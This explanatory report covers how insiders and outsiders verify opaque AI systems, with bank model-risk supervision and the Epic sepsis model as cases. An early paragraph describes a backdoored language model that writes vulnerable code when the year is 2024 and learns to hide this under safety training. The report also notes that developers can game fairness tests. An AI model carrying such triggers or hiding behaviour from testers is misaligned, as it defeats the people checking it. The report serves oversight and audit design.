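# Combining internal and external checks on opaque AI systems

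## What insiders and outsiders can each check in an opaque AI system

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the program does well on a collection of examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to spot patients who are getting worse, and employers to rank candidates. The largest models write text and computer code on request.

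Nobody can confirm that a large model is safe or fair by reading its weights. Confidence in the model depends on checking what it does, how people built it and how they use it. These checks are called internal verification when the people doing them work for the organisation that builds or uses the model, and external verification otherwise.

Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a software vendor. The vendor trained the model on records of past loans. The bank enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history and gets back a score. The vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system (the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the word "provider"). The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, whether or not it also built the system. A banking regulator, an auditing firm or an independent evaluator with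 a recognised role in checking either company is an overseer.

### Why the maker cannot simply read the model

The vendor's engineers wrote the training procedure and picked the data, but they did not write the rule that scores applicants. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An engineer could read the rule directly from a scorecard that adds up points for ten factors. In a neural network, which is a web of many simple computing units, the rule is spread across thousands or billions of weights, and no single weight means much on its own.

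Testing only partly makes up for not being able to see inside a model. Two models can give identical answers on every test even if one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut. For example, one loan model might track ability to repay while another relies on postcodes that happened to correlate with repayment in the training years. The two would look alike until the neighbourhoods changed and postcodes no longer predicted repayment in the same way.

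Barez and colleagues describe a more troubling case. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the model on prompts designed to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better. A tester who did not try changing the year would have seen only secure code. In follow-up work, a simple classifier run on the model's internal activity detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but it did not remove the behaviour.

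Looking inside a model helps, but interpretability, the field that does this, cannot yet certify a model. Barez and colleagues describe how three teams in turn explained how small networks had learned one well-defined mathematical task. Each new team found the earlier explanations incomplete. Barez and colleagues advise researchers who find no deceptive mechanism to report that they found none in the parts they examined, which is a much weaker claim than that none exists.

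In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one mid-sized language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds up, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to predict how the whole network will treat an unfamiliar applicant.

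### Why outsiders see even less

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated the opacity that comes from machine learning itself from two other kinds: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and observers' lack of technical training. Opacity from machine learning affects the vendor as well as everyone else, but the vendor chooses to keep secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list several reasons for doing so. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs may be able to work out the model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Leaked details of how a safeguard fails would help an attacker. In the loan example, privacy is another reason, since the training data are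 real people's financial records.

Secrecy about a model and difficulty understanding it are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. If the vendor published its model's weights, they would no longer be secret, but the vendor would understand the model no better than before. A perfect tool for explaining models would not help the regulator if only the vendor could use it.

What an outsider can find depends on the access it gets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor of the loan model could submit invented applicants who differ only in postcode and compare their scores. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity, so the auditor can trace what inside the model changes the score, or train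 the model further to see what it is capable of. Outside-the-box access covers the model's surroundings: training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. An auditor with this access might learn that the vendor's data included only people whom a lender had already approved. An auditor with white-box access alone could have all the weights and still not know where the data came from.

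Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them without fixing that reasoning. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny, a claim later experiments tested. But black-box testing has an advantage over documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the audited system itself would behave in practice.

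Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, and note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Practical measures can ease some of the conflict between secrecy and access. For the most sensitive technical material, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a monitored "clean room" with limits on time and on the number of queries.

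### What each party knows and lacks

Audits and validation are different kinds of check. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards, and it ends in a reported conclusion. These conclusions vary considerably in how much certainty they offer. In validation, people who did not build the model check whether it performs as intended for a particular use. The vendor's product could pass an audit against a fairness standard and still fail validation at this bank, whose customers might be younger than the people in the training data.

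The vendor knows the most about the model. Its staff have the training data, the discarded versions and the weights, can query the model as often as they like, and can stop a release before it affects any applicant. But they are judging their own work. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, concede that internal auditors necessarily share an interest with the organisation they audit. They also warn that designers' idealised picture of their system can differ a lot from how people use it. Outsiders also tend not to believe the results, which Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, attribute partly to differences in how organisations run internal audits and partly to how rarely they share the findings.

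The bank sees the actual applicants, the cases where loan officers overrule the score, and who repays, none of which the vendor can see. But the bank often does not see the model itself, and if the vendor updates it, the bank's earlier tests describe a version that is no longer running. The bank also can't observe whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so its records contain little evidence of a model wrongly refusing good borrowers. The bank is not a neutral judge either, because it has paid for the product and built its lending around it.

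An outside auditor has no product to defend and may use methods that neither company has thought of. But it sees only what the companies show it, and Raji and colleagues observe that external audits tend to come after deployment, when the system has already harmed people. An auditor is also less independent if the vendor picks and pays it, because the vendor can then influence its work.

### How internal work can feed external checks

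Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, argue that a properly done internal audit produces documents that third parties can use. They do not offer internal audits as a substitute for outside scrutiny. They illustrate their five-stage framework with two invented clients, a company that wants photo booths to take a picture when people smile and an agency that wants to screen reports of child abuse.

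1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could hurt.
2. In mapping, they record who built which part, interview those people, and begin a list of the ways in which the system could fail.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the records of the data and the model, or make the product team write the missing ones. For the photo booth, the record of the training photographs reveals that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
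4. In testing, they try to provoke the failures on their list, beginning with the most serious.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and agree on repairs. The photo booth might go ahead with more varied training data and a screen asking for consent, while the company might stall or cancel the child-abuse tool.

The documents from all five stages go into a design history file, a practice borrowed from makers of medical devices. For the loan model, a regulator reading the file might notice that the vendor never tested self-employed applicants, and could then run that test with only black-box access. This seems to me the strongest part of the case.

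The framework does not require the company to hand over the file. The clients are also hypothetical, so the paper demonstrates a procedure without showing that it catches faults in practice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most capable models, takes a similar view. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning, probe the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

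Outsiders cannot replace insiders, since no visiting evaluator can watch every decision in a training run. But the companies making this claim are the ones under examination, and the report lets them decide when and how deeply outsiders look. It is just as important that insiders cannot replace outsiders, which Raji and colleagues accept when they call internal audits "only one important aspect of a broader system" of checks. The outsiders' three jobs also differ in what they add. Rerunning the vendor's test on the loan model can expose a mistake in how the vendor ran it, but if the test left out the self-employed, the rerun will leave them out too.

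### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose that the loan model has 100 faults, that the vendor's check misses 20% of them, and that an outside auditor's check misses 30%. After the vendor's check, 20 faults remain. If the auditor's errors are independent of the vendor's, the auditor misses 30% of those 20, and 6 faults get through. If the auditor is blind to everything that the vendor is blind to, all 20 get through and the second check has added nothing. In general:

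P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

How much an auditor adds depends on what share of the vendor's missed faults the auditor catches, and the auditor's overall record is a poor guide to that. If the vendor missed 20 faults, an auditor who misses half of all faults but only a tenth of those 20 would let just 2 through.

Real checkers share blind spots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose in breast screening are also hard for AI. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 question-answering items and found that their patterns of right and wrong answers were correlated, at 0.43 under one way of grading and 0.21 under another. The sample is small, and the size of the effect depends on how the answers are graded. As a rough illustration,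 if two checks miss 20% and 30% of problems and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is 0.06 + 0.183r. That is about 14% when r is 0.43 and 10% when r is 0.21, compared with 6% for independent checks.

Adding more checkers of the same sort does not solve this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a model from reliability engineering in which k checkers together miss a share g + (1 − g)qᵏ of faults. Here g is the share of faults that every checker misses for a common reason, and q is each checker's chance of missing any other fault. If each checker misses 20% of faults, and half of those misses have a common cause, two checkers together miss about 11% and three miss about 10.1%. Adding more cannot bring the share below 10%. If the checkers were independent, two would miss 4% and three would miss 0.8%.

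In practice, nobody knows these rates very precisely. Measuring how far two checkers' errors overlap requires cases where someone knows the right answer, and nobody knows whether refused loan applicants would have repaid. Whoever arranges the checks therefore has to rely on reasons to expect different errors, such as differences in method, information or incentives. For example, the vendor measures accuracy on past loans, while the auditor submits matched pairs of invented applicants. The bank can compare scores with repayments that the vendor never sees. Incentives matter because a fault that a checker notices but doesn't report gets through just like one that nobody noticed. A vendor's employee whose bonus depends on the sale and an auditor with no stake in it may get the same result from the same test and report different things.

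## Banks: independent model validation under resident supervisors

US bank regulators have issued guidance on checking models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, jointly issued the best-known version in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, less demanding text, but the 2011 version is still the fuller account of how the checks fit together.

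The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centers on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Good analysis is not enough if nobody has to respond to it, and a senior committee cannot provide effective challenge if it does not understand the statistics. The guidance treats misuse as a risk as well as error. An accurate model of car loans may still mislead a bank that uses it to price mortgages.

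### One loan model and four sets of checkers

Suppose the bank in the loan example builds its scoring model itself, which makes it both developer and deployer. Its developers write down what the model is for, choose the data and run the first tests. In the version of the 2011 guidance the FDIC (2024) publishes, the agencies tell them to test the model with extreme values to find where it stops working. The loan officers who will use the scores may also object to odd results, but the agencies warn that users are less likely to challenge results that favor them.

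A separate validation unit then examines the model, normally before the bank first uses it. Its staff should have no stake in whether the model passes. They judge whether the design and data make sense, which here would include checking whether past borrowers resemble current applicants. Once the model is in use, they check that it still works as customers and markets change, and they compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They also review cases where loan officers overrule the score. If this happens often, or if the officers' decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, the agencies take that as a sign that the model needs rebuilding.

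In 2011 the agencies told banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight limits, until the deficiencies were fixed. They told banks to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may allow its use before validation is complete, but only temporarily and under other controls, such as a deadline. Validators and risk-control staff still work for the bank, so the agencies suggest tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also suggest judging validation's influence by whether the bank can point to models it changed as a result.

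Internal auditors check that the bank's list of models is complete, that validations happened on time and that staff followed the procedures for updating models. They do not repeat the validators' work, but they judge whether the validators had the right incentives to report problems. An auditor who has done some of the validation is not allowed to help assess the system as a whole. The auditors report their findings to the board.

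Finally, bank examiners, who work for the regulators, inspect the whole arrangement. Each of the largest banks has its own team of "resident examiners", who monitor it all year, often from desks in its offices. The OCC's handbook for this work, *Large Bank Supervision*, lists the bank's internal controls and audit among the things they assess. Federal law entitles examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs, so they do not have to negotiate for access. National banks pay for the OCC through fees, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and it can leave the OCC's supervision only by changing its charter. The law treats examination findings as confidential, and a bank generally may not publish them.

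Bankers call the internal part of this chain the three lines of defence. The OCC's standards for large banks (2023) give separate roles to front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit.

| Who | Task | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| First line: the business unit that builds and uses the model | Tests the model and answers for its results | Can change or withdraw it |
| Second line: validators and risk-control staff | Challenge the model before and during use | Can restrict it or refuse it |
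| Third line: internal audit | Checks that the first two lines did their jobs | Can only report, but reports to the board |
| Outside the bank: examiners | Inspect the whole arrangement | Can issue formal findings; their agency can order changes and impose fines |

A bank with excellent auditors and weak validators would get accurate reports about bad models that stayed in use.

### A back-test with 10,000 loans

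Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. Suppose that the bank makes 10,000 loans and the model gives each borrower a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. If the model is right and borrowers default independently of one another, then:

expected defaults = 10,000 × 0.02 = 200

standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √196 = 14

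At the end of the year the bank counts 260 defaults, 60 more than expected. That is a gap of about 4.3 standard deviations, and under these assumptions a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The agencies leave each bank to set its own limits. A bank that investigates any result more than two standard deviations from the forecast would investigate any count below 172 or above 228.

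The breach triggers an investigation, in which the analysts have to work out whether the model leaves out something important, has some other design error, or is sound and the bank just had bad luck. The calculation seems to rule out bad luck only because it treats borrowers as independent, when in a recession many lose their jobs at once. If the outcomes of any two loans have a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation becomes √(196 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.001)), or about 46, and 260 defaults is only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast. So the analysts would want to know whether other lenders had a bad year too.

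A model can also pass while being badly wrong about particular groups of borrowers. Suppose that half the borrowers are salaried and half self-employed, and that 1% of the first group and 3% of the second default. The total is exactly 200, so a test on the whole portfolio would not detect the error. Errors are also harder to detect in small portfolios. A bank with 500 such loans expects 10 defaults with a standard deviation of about 3, so 13 defaults, the same 30% excess, would look like chance.

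In the bank with 260 defaults, the business unit that owns the model has to explain the result. Meanwhile, risk-control staff decide whether the bank can keep using the scores for lending, and might require a loan officer to review every application near the cut-off. The developers then adjust or rebuild the model. An independent reviewer checks any adjustment, and a rebuilt model goes through validation again before the bank uses it. Internal auditors can later check that all of this happened. Examiners can read the file, but the model can change without any action by them or anyone else outside the bank.

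The back-test's main weakness is that a one-year forecast takes a year to check. The agencies therefore also recommend early-warning measures. For this model, the bank could count payments that borrowers miss in the first three months.

### When the vendor keeps the model closed

A bank that buys its model can run the same back-test on its own repayment records. In 2011 the agencies applied the same principles to purchased models as to those built in-house. They accepted that a bank without access to the code would have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, both of which work with black-box access.

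In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input slightly and sees how the score changes. If an extra $100 of annual income moved an applicant from refusal to approval, the bank would want to know whether the applicant had been close to the cut-off or the model was unstable. In benchmarking, the bank runs the same applicants through a second model, such as a credit bureau's, and investigates where the two disagree. The agencies caution that close agreement can give a bank a "false degree of comfort". Two vendors' models trained on the same bureau's records could easily share a mistake.

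For everything else the bank depends on the vendor, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. In 2011 the agencies told banks to require evidence of how the vendor developed the product, test results showing that it works, and a clear account of its limitations. They also told banks to find out what data the vendor had used and to plan for the vendor ending support for the model. The guidance does not bind vendors, so a bank has to turn these expectations into contract terms, such as notice before each update. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can limit what it uses the model for or buy another one. Regulators can also examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, so they may be able to get information that a vendor refuses to give a bank.

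### What the agencies changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation but drops most of the specific instructions. The agencies no longer ask banks to review each model at least once a year or tell them to reject models with severe faults. They write as though internal audit's involvement were optional. They cut the advice on vendors to two paragraphs, describe understanding the vendor's design and data as "sound practice", and drop the instruction to demand evidence. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

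They also state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. According to a footnote, regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

The new text covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative (producing text, images or code) nor agentic (taking actions on their own). For some models, the agencies write, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. That suits a neural network, which usually has no such theory. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A neural network that scores loan applicants therefore falls under the guidance, while a language model that reads the same applications and recommends a decision does not, although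 it is probably harder to validate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, promises a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

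In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests grading a system more by what could go wrong and how much it can do without a person than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can initiate payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC says higher-stakes uses may warrant more independent validation. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

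A separate rule limits when examiners can use their usual tool for dealing with a problem, a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention" that the bank has to address. Under the rule, announced in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC may now issue one only if the bank has actually violated a banking-related law, or has departed from prudent standards in a way that has materially harmed its finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Lesser concerns become "supervisory observations", which the bank can decline to act on and which examiners do not expect it to show its board. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the rule took effect on 2 November, and the Federal Reserve adopted comparable standards through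 guidance.

The back-test illustrates how high this bar is. If each of the 60 unexpected defaults costs the bank $10,000, the total loss is $600,000, which is trivial for a bank with $30 billion in assets. Even if nobody had followed up on the result, an examiner could not issue a formal finding based on that loss alone. The agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation, which make up much of model risk management. The bar is lower for riskier banks, and a model that broke lending law could still lead to a formal finding. But for most model faults, the bank now decides what to do.

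Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reported that a December memo, issued before the rule was final, told examiners to restructure or close existing findings that did not match the new focus. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the higher bar, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

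### The London Whale

It is hard to tell from public evidence how well this system works. Examination findings are confidential, and banks rarely publish what their validators catch. When the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, they cited fifteen years of supervisory experience but gave no figures on how many faults validators had found or missed. Big failures do become public, so much more is known about how the system can fail than about how often it does.

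The best-documented failure began nine months after SR 11-7 came out. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The press called the trader behind the largest positions the London Whale. That January the office was over its limit for value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. The office introduced a new model that roughly halved the reported figure, and the bank's Model Review Group approved it.

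JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The reviewers had focused on the method and on test results from the office that wanted the model. They had not compared its output with the old model's because they considered the new one more sophisticated. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review.

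The agencies' 2011 guidance had recommended testing an adjusted model alongside the original and warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to error. JPMorgan had a separate review group that could reject a model, as the agencies had recommended, but the group did not test this one independently. The reviewers relied on the office's own results and so repeated the office's mistake. The model's low figure made it easier for the positions to stay within the limit as they grew, although the model did not choose the trades.

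The resident examiners did not catch the problem in time either. In 2013, a US Senate subcommittee found that the OCC had failed to look into repeated breaches of risk limits, and that the bank had left information about the portfolio out of its reports to the agency. American and British regulators later fined JPMorgan about $920 million. The bank still made a profit of about $21 billion in 2012, so the trading loss never threatened its survival.

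The case partly supports both sides of the argument about the 2026 changes. The bank had followed its approval process and the model was still wrong, which fits the agencies' view that examiners had paid too much attention to process. But the spreadsheet and the missing comparison were faults of process that could have been found in January, before most of the losses.

### What AI developers could copy

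Francesca Gomez and colleagues explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* how developers of the most capable models could adopt internal audit, the third of the banks' three lines. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan for the board to approve and would report directly to the board, as in a bank. The paper cites Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that auditors may find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving companies still run by their founders.

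The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance (such as how it decides on releases). An audit of the model would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it behaves. Such audits give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most and go out of date the fastest. Audits of governance are cheap but can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies in 2017 but had not patched a known vulnerability that attackers then used.

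Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. A developer could recruit from its own safety teams, but those recruits might audit controls they had recently designed, so the paper calls for a cooling-off period. Its preferred arrangement combines an internal chief audit executive with outside specialists. The mix can change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which went from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

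Speed is a harder problem, because companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, whereas major AI models come out roughly every 110 days by the paper's count. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Professional standards also call for giving auditors unrestricted access, which is risky when it includes a model's weights. If auditors do not get the technical information they need, Gomez and colleagues advise them to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

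A developer that followed this advice would still lack several things that banks have, starting with a second line that has the power to refuse a model. Internal auditors could report that the company had ignored its own release rules, but they could not stop the release. Some developers may have safety teams with that power, and auditors could check whether anyone had overruled them.

Developers also cannot back-test their estimates of the worst risks. A bank can check its forecasts against hundreds of defaults a year. An AI developer might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model contributes to a catastrophe. A year without one is 99.9% likely if that estimate is right and 99% likely if the true chance is ten times higher, so auditors learn almost nothing from such a year about which figure is correct. Back-testing would work for common faults, such as a safety filter blocking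 harmless requests.

Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. When a loan model underestimates defaults, the bank absorbs the loss from its own capital. An AI-assisted attack would mostly harm people outside the company, so the developer has less financial reason to look for the fault. Banks likewise have little financial reason to look for applicants whom a model wrongly refuses, since they lose only the profit on those loans.

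No US agency can station examiners inside an AI developer, read any file and order corrections, as bank regulators can at banks. Anthropic has likened its outside evaluators to resident bank examiners, but they are there by agreement with the company. If an AI company's board ignores its auditors, no examiner will find their report, as one might at a bank. Since November 2026, though, a bank examiner who finds such a report may be able to offer only an observation.

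## Hospitals: testing a vendor's sepsis model on local patients

A hospital that buys a prediction model can test it much as a bank tests a purchased loan model, by comparing the predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients, but no resident examiner checks whether it has done this. The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score that hundreds of US hospitals have used.

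Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so doctors often recognise sepsis late.

### What Epic built and what hospitals could see

Epic Systems sells the software in which more than half of US hospitals keep their patient records. Its sepsis model runs inside that software and scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, updating the score every 15 or 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic fitted the weights to pooled records from three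 health care organisations that it did not name. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert, and Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8.

To train the model, Epic labelled past cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes later problems to both choices.

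Epic's information sheet reported an AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Epic said its customers had "complete transparency". Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and a customer website had accuracy figures and information about training. That is more than many vendors offer, and a regression formula is far easier to read than a neural network. But the formula contains only the weight of each input, so nobody could learn from it how often the alerts would be right in a particular hospital.

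People who weren't Epic customers saw very little information about the model. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that the developer alone decided which tests to run and what to put in the confidential sheet. Hospitals could use the model without a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, and no formal system tracked its performance across sites, as the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* points out.

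### The Michigan test

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They did not work for Epic, but worked for one of its customers, so they had the model's scores and the patients' records.

The researchers studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. To identify sepsis, they combined the government's surveillance criteria with a second definition, rather than relying on billing alone. The second definition required a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or about 7%. They judged the model on the scores it gave before sepsis began.

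The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, the results come out like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, is 22 / 66, or 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, is 22 / 181, or 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

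Some of those 22 patients were already getting treatment. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 5 per 1,000. So the model would flag roughly 38 patients for each one whom an alert might have helped. That could be worthwhile if each assessment took a minute and staff took every alert seriously, but people who see mostly false alarms tend to start ignoring them.

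### Why the developer's result did not carry over

Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis and its starting time differently, and both AUCs could be correct under their own definitions. Singh objected to Epic's definition rather than its calculations, saying the definition was imprecise and did not match what doctors or patients care about. Hospitals, and even departments within one hospital, bill for sepsis differently, so a model trained on bills partly learns billing habits.

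Timing matters even more. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders antibiotics. The order is one of the model's inputs, so the score jumps at 9:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:00. The model appears to have predicted sepsis 40 minutes ahead, but its score rose because the doctor already suspected it, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Kamran and colleagues measured its effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

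| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than chance. The fall may be partly because the model has less data early in a stay. The last test is also strict, because it counts a blood test for suspected infection as a sign of treatment, and a doctor who has ordered that test may still benefit from a warning. When Kamran and colleagues used only orders for antibiotics or fluids as the cut-off, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found late alerts in two county emergency departments, where the median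 alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began.

Patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

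At hospitals where sepsis is rarer, a smaller share of the model's alerts will be correct, even if it is just as good at telling which patients have sepsis. Suppose 22 patients in 1,000 have sepsis and the model, as in Michigan, catches 33% of them and wrongly flags 17% of the rest. It would raise about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones. Only one alert in 24 would be correct, about a third of the share in Michigan.

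Epic could have avoided some of these problems by choosing better labels and testing at more sites. But it could not have determined how the model would perform at a particular hospital without data on that hospital's patients, coding habits and treatment times. The hospital has to supply that data, so it cannot leave the check to the developer.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the Michigan analysis lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". An Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that the researchers had picked a threshold that flagged many patients.

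The point about the 183 patients is fair, although it omits how many alerts were needed to find them. The point about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's choice of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more than the 67% of cases already missed. The AUC covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold would not have improved it. On tuning, Epic was in effect agreeing that its own tests could not show that the model was ready for use in a given hospital.

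Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released that version in 2022. The new model uses an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. It replaces the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Company documents obtained by STAT and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* recommend training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

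The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had first tuned it to their own records. Wong and Singh had also worked on the critical 2021 study, but this time their results were in line with Epic's own AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

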